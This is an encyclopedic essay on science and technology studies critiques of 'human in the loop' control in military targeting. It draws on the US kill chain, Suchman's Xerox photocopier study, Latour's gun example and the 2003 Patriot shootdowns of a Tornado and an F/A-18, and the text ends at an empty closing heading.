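# Science and technology studies critiques of human control in military targeting

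## What "human in the loop" means in military targeting

In military usage, a human in the loop is a person who must act or approve before a weapon system attacks. Officials use the phrase when asked whether machines now choose whom to kill. In June 2026, for example, the journalist Amoussou (2026) reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that a Pentagon official had assured Bloomberg that the department's artificial intelligence (AI) tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

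Some anthropologists and sociologists think this answer misdescribes the situation. They work in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use technologies and knowledge, often through close observation of people at work. On their account, perception and judgment arise from arrangements of people, screens, procedures and organisations, so pointing to one human somewhere in the sequence settles little.

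### From finding to striking

Soldiers call that sequence, from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result, the kill chain. The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual of joint targeting, describes them in detail. Suppose a drone's camera passes over a lorry under some trees near a front line.

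At the find step, sensor operators and intelligence analysts decide whether to examine the lorry further. The intelligence staff has already set priorities for what to watch. The analysts can treat the lorry as a potential target, hand it to a slower planning process, keep looking, discard it, or add it to a list of things that forces must not strike. At the fix step, they turn more sensors on the lorry, confirm what and exactly where it is, and estimate how long the chance to attack will last. This step produces a "positive identification". From then on someone has to track the lorry, and if they lose it they will probably have to fix or even find it again.

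In the target step, people decide whether to attack the lorry. Operations staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Specialists choose a suitable weapon and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. A military lawyer advises, and an authorised commander approves or declines the attack. If the likely harm exceeds set criteria, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides instead. In the engage step, a weapon crew must receive and understand the order, and checks on the lorry's identity continue through the attack. Afterwards, analysts make a first estimate of the damage, and a commander may authorise a second attack if the weapon plainly missed.

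Analysts settle the lorry's identity at the fix stage, so the commander receives a target that has already been described, located and ranked. The commander then approves an attack on an enemy supply vehicle rather than on a grey shape under trees. The manual provides for further checks by the operations staff and around the moment of attack, so the commander need not rely on the analysts' identification alone. But the staff validate a target largely by comparing it, as identified, with a set of rules, and a misidentified target can pass that check.

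The lorry is a target of opportunity. For planned targets, commanders approve a whole prioritised list in advance, and the six steps then mostly confirm earlier decisions. A single armed aircraft, by contrast, can carry out every step itself, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs recommend doing "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". In both planned and urgent cases, much of the deciding is done before anyone gives final approval. The Pentagon approved a new edition of this doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. According to Amoussou's account of Bloomberg's reporting, a human operator starts each action under the older rules, while under the new ones AI is expected to start some of the steps with a human supervising.

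### In, on and out of the loop

Two related phrases developed from "human in the loop". With a human on the loop, the machine selects targets and attacks while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so "without any human input or interaction", according to a definition quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026). The Pentagon prefers its own terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates in the loop with "semi-autonomous" weapons and on the loop with "operator-supervised" ones.

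Whether a human is in the loop or on it depends on policy as well as hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop by policy. Full autonomy dates back at least to the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches an area for enemy radars and destroys them without further instruction.

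A person can also be in the loop at several points. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) gives the example of CODE, an American project for groups of cooperating drones. The operator draws a box on the map for the drones to search, confirms each target they propose, and then accepts the plan of attack.

All these terms rest on the same picture, in which a machine proposes an action and a separate person judges the proposal and takes responsibility by approving it. This picture appears in both design rules and ideas of accountability. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires the screens and controls of such weapons to be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by marking which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. DiNapoli cites the view that keeping a human in the loop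 helps ensure that "an actual person is accountable for the actions of an AI system". When Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* canvassed former commanders in 2026, the retired Air Force general David Deptula said the critical distinction was between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

This picture is useful because it gives an inquiry someone to question and a designer a definite place to put the button. Many diplomats and campaigners already want more than a button. They call for "meaningful human control", meaning control that is informed and deliberate rather than a formality. STS scholars go further and doubt that the human and the machine were ever as separate as the picture requires.

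### Whom forces may attack, and what the software does

The principle of distinction in international humanitarian law allows forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts it among the rules that govern any use of AI in war. The chapter *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) treats the ability to tell combatants from non-combatants as the foundation of lawful killing in war.

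Talk of "precision" tends to obscure what the rule requires. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, a central figure in this literature, distinguishes whether a weapon hits what its crew aimed at from whether that was a valid target. A missile can land within a metre of its aim point and still kill a family whom somebody had wrongly listed as fighters. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who defends automation, argued in 2021 that misidentification by people is the biggest cause of mistaken attacks, and that militaries have a moral duty to find out whether AI would do better. Suchman replies that the software reproduces the categories and guesses in its data, and so cannot improve on them. She explains how errors get in, but does not show that the software makes more of them than tired analysts do. Work himself called his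 view a hypothesis still to be proved.

Software enters the kill chain through autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The ICRC (2022) adds that the weapon triggers its own strike when sensor information matches a generalised "target profile". A decision-support system, by contrast, gathers data and proposes or ranks targets or actions for people to approve. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides decision-support systems into those that process intelligence and those that nominate targets.

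An autonomous weapon and a decision-support system may run identical code. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* describes the same type of target-recognition software as a possible basis for autonomous weapons and as a possible aid to human decisions. If the software classifies a lorry as an enemy vehicle, an autonomous weapon attacks it, whereas a decision-support system adds it to a list on someone's screen. The difference between the two depends entirely on what the person at that screen is able to do.

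States have been negotiating over autonomous weapons since 2013, using definitions that centre on the weapon. Decision-support systems largely fall outside those definitions because a person formally approves each strike, but they account for much of the current use of AI in targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that US forces used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is an average of one target about every three minutes. The average does not measure how long anyone looked at a given target, since many teams work at once and some of the targets may have been on file for years.

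Davidovic doubts that the final click to approve a target deserves its moral weight. She sees no important difference between picking out one target on a given body of evidence and defining a set of targets within a box on equally good evidence. She thinks the decision should depend on whether the system makes fewer mistakes with a person confirming each target or without one. Her objection to the loop differs from the STS critique, and a reader can accept either without the other.

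### How to study people who will not let you watch

STS researchers prefer to observe work directly, but armed forces seldom let them observe targeting, so they study it indirectly. Suchman (2018) approached it through a project on immersive simulations for military training and through the campaign against "killer robots". Her *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2023) is a critical reading of what military thinkers have written about awareness and decision. Others rely on cockpit and radio transcripts, inquiry reports, interviews with former personnel, manuals, and the demonstrations that software companies give customers. Researchers also depend heavily on journalists. Suchman draws on the work of Azmat Khan of the *New York Times*, whose team combined an analysis of more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian deaths with five years of visits to the places concerned.

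In *Tracking and Targeting* (2017), Suchman, Follis and Weber briefly demonstrate the method using gun-sight video from a US Apache helicopter over Baghdad in July 2007, leaked by the army analyst Chelsea Manning, and testimony from Ethan McCord, an infantryman on the ground that day. The crew mistook two Reuters journalists' cameras for weapons. They had some grounds for alarm, because other men nearby carried what look like a rifle and a grenade launcher, and McCord's unit was close by. After the first attack, a van stopped to pick up a wounded man. The crew reported a black vehicle of a type they associated with insurgents, "possibly picking up bodies and weapons", and received permission to fire based on that report. The van was blue, the rescuers were evidently unarmed, and the driver had his two small children with him.

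There was a human in the loop, and the crew asked for permission and waited for it. The three scholars are interested in how a radio report, a stereotype about vehicles and fear for a nearby patrol led the crew to treat a rescue as a target. The tape also supports the blunter reading that the crew is simply to blame, since they can be heard urging the wounded man to pick up a weapon so that they could shoot again.

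This kind of evidence has serious limits. Records mostly become public when a strike has gone wrong or someone has leaked them, and attacks that a lawyer or analyst stopped leave hardly any trace, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these records. Witnesses at an inquiry have careers to protect, manuals describe how things ought to go, and vendors give demonstrations to sell their products. The scholars have commitments too, and Suchman is open about hers, which include long-term disarmament. These limits don't make their readings wrong, but the material is much better evidence of how a failure came about than of how often such failures occur.

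### The critique in three claims

STS scholars' broadest claim is that agency, the capacity to act, arises from relations among people and machines and belongs to no single part. This view is known as distributed agency. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (Suchman, 2006) shifts the question from how human-like a machine is to how people and machines come to count as similar or different in practice. In the case of the lorry, the decision to attack would belong to a particular arrangement, which Suchman calls a configuration, of the analysts, the criteria they worked from, the software that flagged the vehicle and the commander. No single strike could refute this view, because it is largely advice about where to look. It is useful only if tracing the relations explains outcomes that remain puzzling when one looks at individuals.

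STS scholars also argue that situational awareness, the understanding of what is going on around an operation, is produced by arrangements of people, devices and procedures rather than by any one person's mind. Suchman, Follis and Weber describe what militaries imagine as all-round awareness as "highly formatted and constrained modes of professional vision", spread over people in different places and of different rank. (Professional vision is the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin's term for the trained, shared ways of seeing that members of a profession teach and enforce.) Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) reach a similar view in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, which treats the people, organisation and technology involved in targeting as a single sociotechnical system. They argue that such a system strips a target of its context and builds it up moment by moment from whatever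 data are available. The claim that these arrangements produce situational awareness would be wrong if sharper cameras or better-trained individuals were enough to eliminate misreadings.

Nominal control is formal approval by someone who lacks the time, information or authority to judge or refuse. Critics say that organisations usually build it into the targeting arrangement. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, writes of accountability frameworks "embracing illusions of human oversight". The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that American commanders may still make the final decision, but that the process behind it now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

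Davidovic, a philosopher rather than an STS scholar, describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers test a weapon together with its trained operators. If the combination performs badly, the developers change the display or the training until operators reliably accept the right answer. In her hypothetical example, testers distrust a correct target identification whenever something resembling a school bus is next to the object, so developers remove the distracting detail. Accuracy improves because the machine was right and the people were wrong, but the operator's approval becomes a less meaningful form of control.

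The obvious alternative explanation for a bad strike is that the officer who approved it was careless. The two explanations differ on what would happen if a commander replaced that officer. If the critics are right, the successor, with the same few minutes and the same screen, would go on approving strikes much as before. If successors regularly refused, the fault would look far more like one person's lapse.

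## The photocopier study and the idea of human-machine configuration

STS scholars' doubts about keeping a human in the loop go back to a study of a photocopier. In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman was a doctoral student in anthropology at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, in a laboratory that was trying to build machines people could converse with. Users of one Xerox copier were complaining that it was "too complicated", which puzzled the designers because they thought it was fairly simple. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users. She could see that they were confused but could not work out why, so she decided that she needed video.

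Xerox's remedy was an "expert help system". As Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading*, the idea was that if users could not understand the machine, engineers could design one that understood them. Suchman filmed first-time users of this system and described what she found in a research report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became a book in 1987.

### What the copier could detect

The help system first asked the user to describe the job, for example whether the original was bound. It used the answers to select a plan, a series of steps that the designer had written in advance. It then showed the instructions one display at a time. The last instruction on each display was an action that the copier's sensors could register, such as closing a cover or pressing Start, and doing it brought up the next display.

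After every such action, the program checked the plan backwards from the last step. Printing required a closed cover, for instance, so if the cover was open, the program returned to the instructions for placing the document and closing the cover. This could work well. When two users restarted a job to choose a reduced size, the screen skipped straight to the Start button because the cover was still shut from their first attempt. The program had no record of that attempt and could not detect whether there was a page on the glass. It treated a closed cover as a sign that the user was ready to print, which was correct in this case.

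Suchman picked tasks she knew gave new users trouble, then left her subjects alone with the copier. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people doing one job have to tell each other what they think is happening. She arranged the transcripts in four columns. The first held what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, and the second held the few actions it could detect. The third gave the copier's response, and the fourth gave the designer's reason for it. Reading across a row shows where the users' understanding diverged from the design.

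### Four copies of the first page

In one recording, two users wanted four copies of an unbound document of several pages. On older copiers they would have laid the pages on the glass one by one. This model had a feeder that took the whole stack, and the screen displayed an instruction to load every page. The users seem not to have consulted it, probably because they believed they already knew what to do. The episode runs as follows in Suchman's four columns, slightly condensed.

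| What the users said and did | What the copier detected | What the copier displayed | What the design assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded page one, meaning to copy the pages one at a time | A document in the feeder | An instruction to press Start | The whole document is in the feeder |
| Looked for the button and found it | A press of Start | A message that the copies were ready, and an instruction to remove the original | The job is complete |
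| Asked if it had made "four of the first", looked at the screen, and took the page out | An empty feeder | An instruction to remove the copies | The user is clearing up |
| Asked if the screen said to put the next page in yet, and put it in | A document in the feeder | The instruction to remove the original, again | The original is still there |

The user read the last instruction aloud and said that she had moved the original and put in the second one. Everything then stopped, because she expected the copier to go on to page two, but the program could not continue until someone emptied the feeder.

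All the sensors worked, and the user's mistake was small. But a single sheet in the feeder could be a one-page document or the first page of a longer one, and each message on the screen was brief enough to fit both. The user asked the right question out loud, and a bystander who knew the copier could have corrected her at once. The copier could not hear her, and when she checked the screen, it seemed to confirm what she thought.

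Suchman concedes that a designer could add a test for single sheets. But she regards such a test as a substitute for what an observer learns by listening, and she expects other versions of the problem to be harder to test for.

Other users got stuck in a loop. When the screen told them to slide the document cover shut, they closed a much larger lid instead, which returned the copier to an earlier state and brought back an earlier instruction. One pair took the old instruction for a new one and concluded that they must have done the last step properly, although one of them admitted to having just "banged it down". When a person moves on to the next instruction, it implies that the last step was fine, and the users expected the same of the machine.

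Suchman's interest in such expectations came from ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people make sense of situations and make their actions accountable to one another. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, once had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students still found coherent advice in them, and explained contradictions by supposing that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. A person who has to approve a machine's output may read good reasons into it in much the same way.

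Duguid writes that the exchanges Suchman studied "rarely went according to plan". That may be true, but she had chosen difficult tasks and first-time users, and she deliberately avoided coding the recordings into countable categories. Her study explains how competent people and a working machine can fail together, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### Plans and the people who use them

The help system was built on a theory then dominant in cognitive science, which holds that purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan and that understanding what people are doing means recognising their plan. Suchman argued that plans are a resource people use when they act, much as travellers use a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain. "It is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions", she wrote in the 1987 book, which Svein (2023)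 quotes in *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*.

Suchman used the term "situated action" for action as people actually carry it out in particular circumstances. She illustrated it with a borrowed comparison between two navigators. The European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that the European also steers this way, despite having charted a course.

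In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) argues that even when everything goes according to plan, somebody has to fit the plan to the circumstances, and no plan can fully specify how. Readers often take her to mean that people improvise when plans break down, which she calls a mistranslation. The six steps of the American targeting manual are a plan in this sense. They require analysts to identify a lorry positively, but analysts cannot determine from the steps alone whether a particular grey shape under trees is an enemy supply vehicle. People also cite plans afterwards to account for what they did, so a report that analysts followed every step does not show how they decided what the shape was.

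Plans remain important. A rule that forbids firing without a commander's permission constrains a crew a great deal, even though the crew must still describe the scene to the commander.

The recordings also showed that the users and the copier had unequal access to the situation. The users could draw on the document, the screen and each other, though they could not see the program's reasons. The program had a plan and some sensors, and Suchman compares its view of the users to looking through a keyhole. Two people can usually repair a misunderstanding in seconds because each can see or hear that something is wrong, but a trivial misunderstanding between the users and the copier could end the job.

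### From interface to configuration

The four columns take the boundary between user and machine as given. Suchman later became interested in how that boundary comes about, and returned to the question in *Human/Machine Reconsidered* (1998), partly to criticize her own earlier position, and then at length in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the enlarged edition of the copier book. There she develops the idea of a configuration as an arrangement that makes some actions possible and others hard.

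The word "configuration" is a play on "figure". Suchman (2016) explains in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* that to figure something is to picture it in a certain way, and to configure people and machines is to figure them together. Technologies give such pictures a material form. The help system was built around a picture of the copier as an expert and the user as a novice carrying out a known plan, and its sensors and displays allowed for nothing else.

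Anaesthesia is a clearer example because the capacity to act visibly moves. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman draws on Dawn Goodwin's study of patients undergoing surgery. As a patient goes under, staff, machines and routines gradually take over the work of keeping the body alive, and later that work passes back to the patient. The anaesthetist's skill lies in managing these transfers, partly by reading signs from a patient who cannot speak. Asking whether the patient, the ventilator or the anaesthetist is "really" doing the breathing would not help explain the operation.

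A configuration can also add to what a person can do. Suchman filmed a civil engineer, Andrea, designing a road junction beside a new bridge near San Francisco. Andrea had walked the site and sat through public meetings about it, and she used what she had learned to interpret the drawing on her screen. The software let her work on the junction in ways that a site visit could not. A drone analyst also works on a distant place through a screen, but may never have been there, and so can have far less to check the display against.

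Suchman turned to Karen Barad, a physicist who became a feminist philosopher, for a general theory. "Agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world", Barad writes. On this view, nobody brings a fixed amount of agency to an encounter. Barad starts from Niels Bohr's account of measurement in physics, in which an object and the apparatus that observes it form a single whole. The apparatus makes a "cut" between what is observed and what does the observing, and a different apparatus would make the cut elsewhere. Suchman treats the boundary between person and machine as a cut of this kind, which people draw in practice. The copier's sensors could detect a user loading a page but not asking a question, so only loading the page counted as the user's contribution, and an engineer who added a microphone would have moved that boundary.

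Barad's strongest claim, that individuals do not exist before their interactions, is hard to reconcile with a copier that sat in a warehouse before anyone used it. Barad could answer that designers and factories had already made the copier what it was. But the argument about targeting depends only on the weaker claim that what people and machines can do depends on how they are arranged, and that somebody decided how to divide the tasks between them.

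### The whole weapon system

Suchman and the technology scholar Jutta Weber applied this argument to weapons in *Human–machine autonomies*. Their introduction, reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, traces the history of the word "autonomy". It begins with the Enlightenment idea of a self-contained individual who thinks and acts for himself. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and control, undermined that idea by explaining behaviour through a circuit between a system and its surroundings. A thermostat, for example, regulates a room only as part of such a circuit. Behaviour-based robotics later did something similar with robots that respond directly to their surroundings, without the kind of central plan that ran the copier.

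Suchman and Weber argue that both fields nevertheless brought the old idea back by presenting their machines as intelligent and autonomous in their own right. They then read the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems from 2013 to 2038 with this history in mind, and propose treating autonomy as a product of particular arrangements of people and machines. Suchman used similar terms in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), her briefing to diplomats in Geneva.

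An American missile test shows why the choice of unit of analysis matters. A B-1 bomber launched an experimental anti-ship missile off southern California, and pilots directed it for the first half of its flight. The missile then cut off communication, selected one of three ships and hit an unmanned freighter. The Pentagon described the missile as only semi-autonomous and said that humans were sufficiently represented in its decisions. Someone who looks only at the second half of the flight sees a machine acting alone. The whole weapon system also includes the pilots, the engineers who decided what would count as a target, and the officials who keep secret how the missile selects targets.

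The Pentagon's defence also depends on a wider frame, since there is always a human somewhere in a missile's history. Widening the frame therefore does not necessarily favour the critics. Suchman and Weber openly aim to strengthen the case against automating weapons, so they want to maintain both that human and machine agency are inseparable in modern war and that law and politics must still specify which humans are responsible. These ideas may conflict, and the wider frame alone cannot settle whether they do.

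### Latour's gun

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, had already given things a large role in his explanations of social life. He helped found actor-network theory, whose followers describe the contributions of people and things in the same terms, a rule they call generalised symmetry. Brey (2005) places the theory between the view that artefacts have fixed properties and the view that people merely attribute properties to them. For Latour and his colleagues, an artefact's properties are real but emerge from the network it belongs to. Latour also studied how designers use artefacts to replace some people's actions and constrain those of others.

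Latour's best-known example, in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), is a person with a gun. He rejects both the gun-control campaigners' slogan that guns kill people and the American gun lobby's reply that people kill people. An angry man who meant only to hurt someone may intend to kill once he is holding a gun. The gun also changes when it is in his hand rather than in a drawer. Latour says that the one who acts is a new combination of man and gun, with a goal that neither had before.

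Suchman agrees that capacities to act are relational, but she does not think the symmetry between people and things should obscure what she calls "enduring differences that matter between persons and machines". Although the gun helped to change what the man holding it wanted, only he can hesitate, ask a friend what to do, or stand trial afterwards.

It is harder to say why such differences last. Suchman bases her argument on what machines have so far been unable to do, and says in *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021) that she has been careful not to make claims about the essential nature of humans or machines. Above all, machines have been unable to take part in the open-ended way people work out together what is going on. She thinks engineers make AI work by restricting its surroundings so that only foreseen kinds of event can occur. In 2021 she saw little progress towards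 machines capable of social interaction, and nothing that changed her argument.

That assessment is now badly out of date. Language models can hold conversations, ask users what they mean and correct misunderstandings, and one with access to the user's spoken question about "four of the first" would very probably have caught the mistake. Unequal access remains, but in a different form. A model that can discuss a target intelligently still depends on what sensors recorded and what people chose to enter, and the person reading its answer may have no other information about the place. How unequal the access is must now be established for each system and cannot be inferred from Suchman's general statements about machines.

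### What "configuration" predicts

The claim that everything is relational explains nothing unless the idea of configuration gives us reason to expect something that the idea of "a human plus a tool" does not.

On the simpler view, the person and the tool each have a certain reliability, and a human reviewer works as a second filter behind the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 targets the software proposes are wrong, and that a reviewer with independent evidence approves one wrong target in ten. Then one wrong target in 100 gets through. The general formula is

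P(wrong target approved) = P(software wrong) × P(reviewer approves, given that the software is wrong).

The simpler view assumes that the reviewer's usual error rate of one in ten still applies. The idea of configuration suggests that the rate will be much higher when the reviewer knows the target mainly through the software's own label and picture, just as the copier's user checked her belief against a screen that could only seem to confirm it. If ten of every 100 proposals are wrong and the reviewer approves eight of those ten, eight wrong targets get through, even though the person and the software are the same as before. More training in spotting enemy vehicles would do little to reduce that number, but a separate source of evidence should reduce it a great deal.

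Skill should also depend on the arrangement. The two users probably loaded a single page because they knew how to use older copiers. Automating a task should also create work elsewhere as well as save it. In a study that Suchman discusses, Margun Aanestad found that when surgeons began to operate through small incisions with a camera, the nurses who kept the equipment aligned became more central to the operation, although most accounts of it still treated them as peripheral.

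These expectations would be wrong if reviewers caught the same share of bad targets regardless of how much time they had, what the screen showed and whether they could refuse. There would then be little reason to study the configuration. Human factors engineers would make many of the same predictions without drawing on Barad, so evidence for the predictions is not evidence for her philosophy. STS scholars mainly widen the search to include the people who wrote the categories and the ranks of those allowed to object.

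A search like that needs a stopping point. Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends the frame of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance, and the frame could easily be extended further. One sensible limit is to include a part only if we can say how changing it would have altered what the people involved could see or do. Under that limit, an explanation of the failed copying job would include the copier's lack of a microphone but not Xerox's share price.

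## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the dispute over situational awareness

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Investigators and researchers have often blamed a lack of situational awareness, but they have meant different things by it. Some meant that the soldiers at the screens did not understand what was happening, while others meant that the whole network of radars, headquarters and aircraft had failed to combine the information its parts held. The difference affects whether an army trying to prevent another such mistake starts with its operators or with the way information reaches them.

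### An automatic mode from another war

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air. Its software classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile, and the operators see them as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot, mostly as an Army psychologist. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for nuclear war, so its designers could tolerate a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot operates lower, in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft also use. Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled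 ambiguous cases badly. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode.

In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Officials claimed that Patriots had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. The international relations scholars Bode and Watts (2021) recount in *Meaning-less Human Control* that a congressional report put the figure below 9 per cent. The Army still came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and it then gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode.

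### The Tornado

In 2003 the Patriot batteries' task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a nearby Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's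 pilot and navigator instantly.

The ministry's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure, that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for aircraft without IFF.

The Patriot crew were also without their communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew were isolated, not that the system fired automatically. It thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

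Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, which covered generic threats but gave little attention to Iraqi ones or false alarms. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training, according to an account that Bode and Watts quote. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

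### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second check before anything fired. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone switched a launcher back to "ready".

On 2 April a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot's newest interceptor uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing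 the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, one battery mistook White's aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Central Command's summary did not explain how several operators had mistaken an aircraft for something much faster. The accounts also seem to conflict on discipline. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements may be true, since commanders can decline a board's recommendation.

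The two versions differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but the extra human step failed in both. In Hawley's version, the safeguard was a switch, and the person who ordered its use either did not know what it would do or forgot under pressure. In Central Command's version, people did check, and a second battery's report agreed with the first. But if the same interference affected both radars, the second report made people more confident without giving them any new evidence.

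### What the reviews blamed

Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In Parliament, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) said that "no single cause was to blame". The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors. Besides those already described, they included flight routes planned without considering where the Patriots were, and misleading instructions about flying without IFF.

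The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's whole record in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. It also identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. The various air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. And the Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

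These figures show how a system that was almost always right about friendly aircraft could still be dangerous to trust. Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, so

P(Patriots fire on a given friendly flight) ≈ 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%

P(the victim is friendly, given that Patriots fire) = 2 / 11 ≈ 18%.

Almost one in five Patriot engagements was a mistake, even though the error rate per flight was tiny, because there were so many aircraft in the sky and so few enemy missiles. An instructor could have truthfully told crews that the system hardly ever fired on a friendly aircraft, but a crew looking at a threat on the screen needs to know how often such threats turn out to be friendly. Neither rate is precise, since both are based on only two mistakes.

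Hawley holds the Army responsible and defends the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. He also doubts that better training would be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He would still keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew working by hand.

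### Endsley's three levels

The reviewers used the term "situational awareness" differently. The British board wrote that the crew lacked the information to build situational awareness. The Defense Science Board found it lacking in "our combined air defense system", which included radar aircraft and warships as well as Patriots. Hawley uses the term for something operators lose when automation takes over their work.

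Hawley's usage follows Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides situational awareness into three levels: people perceive the relevant things around them, comprehend what those things mean for their goals, and project what will happen next. A driver might see brake lights, understand that the traffic is stopping, and expect a collision unless she brakes. Endsley treats situational awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the effort of acquiring it and from the decision that follows. A driver may therefore understand the danger and still brake too late, or fail to notice it and avoid a crash by luck.

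Researchers can test an operator's state of knowledge using Endsley's method. They stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens, and ask the operator what is where, what it is doing and what it will do next. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

In another study from 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people choose driving routes with varying amounts of help from a computer adviser, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the elements of the situation about as well as the others but understood them less well. Hawley sees the same difficulty in Patriot crews. A general described it to Hawley's laboratory as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

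### An explanation or a label?

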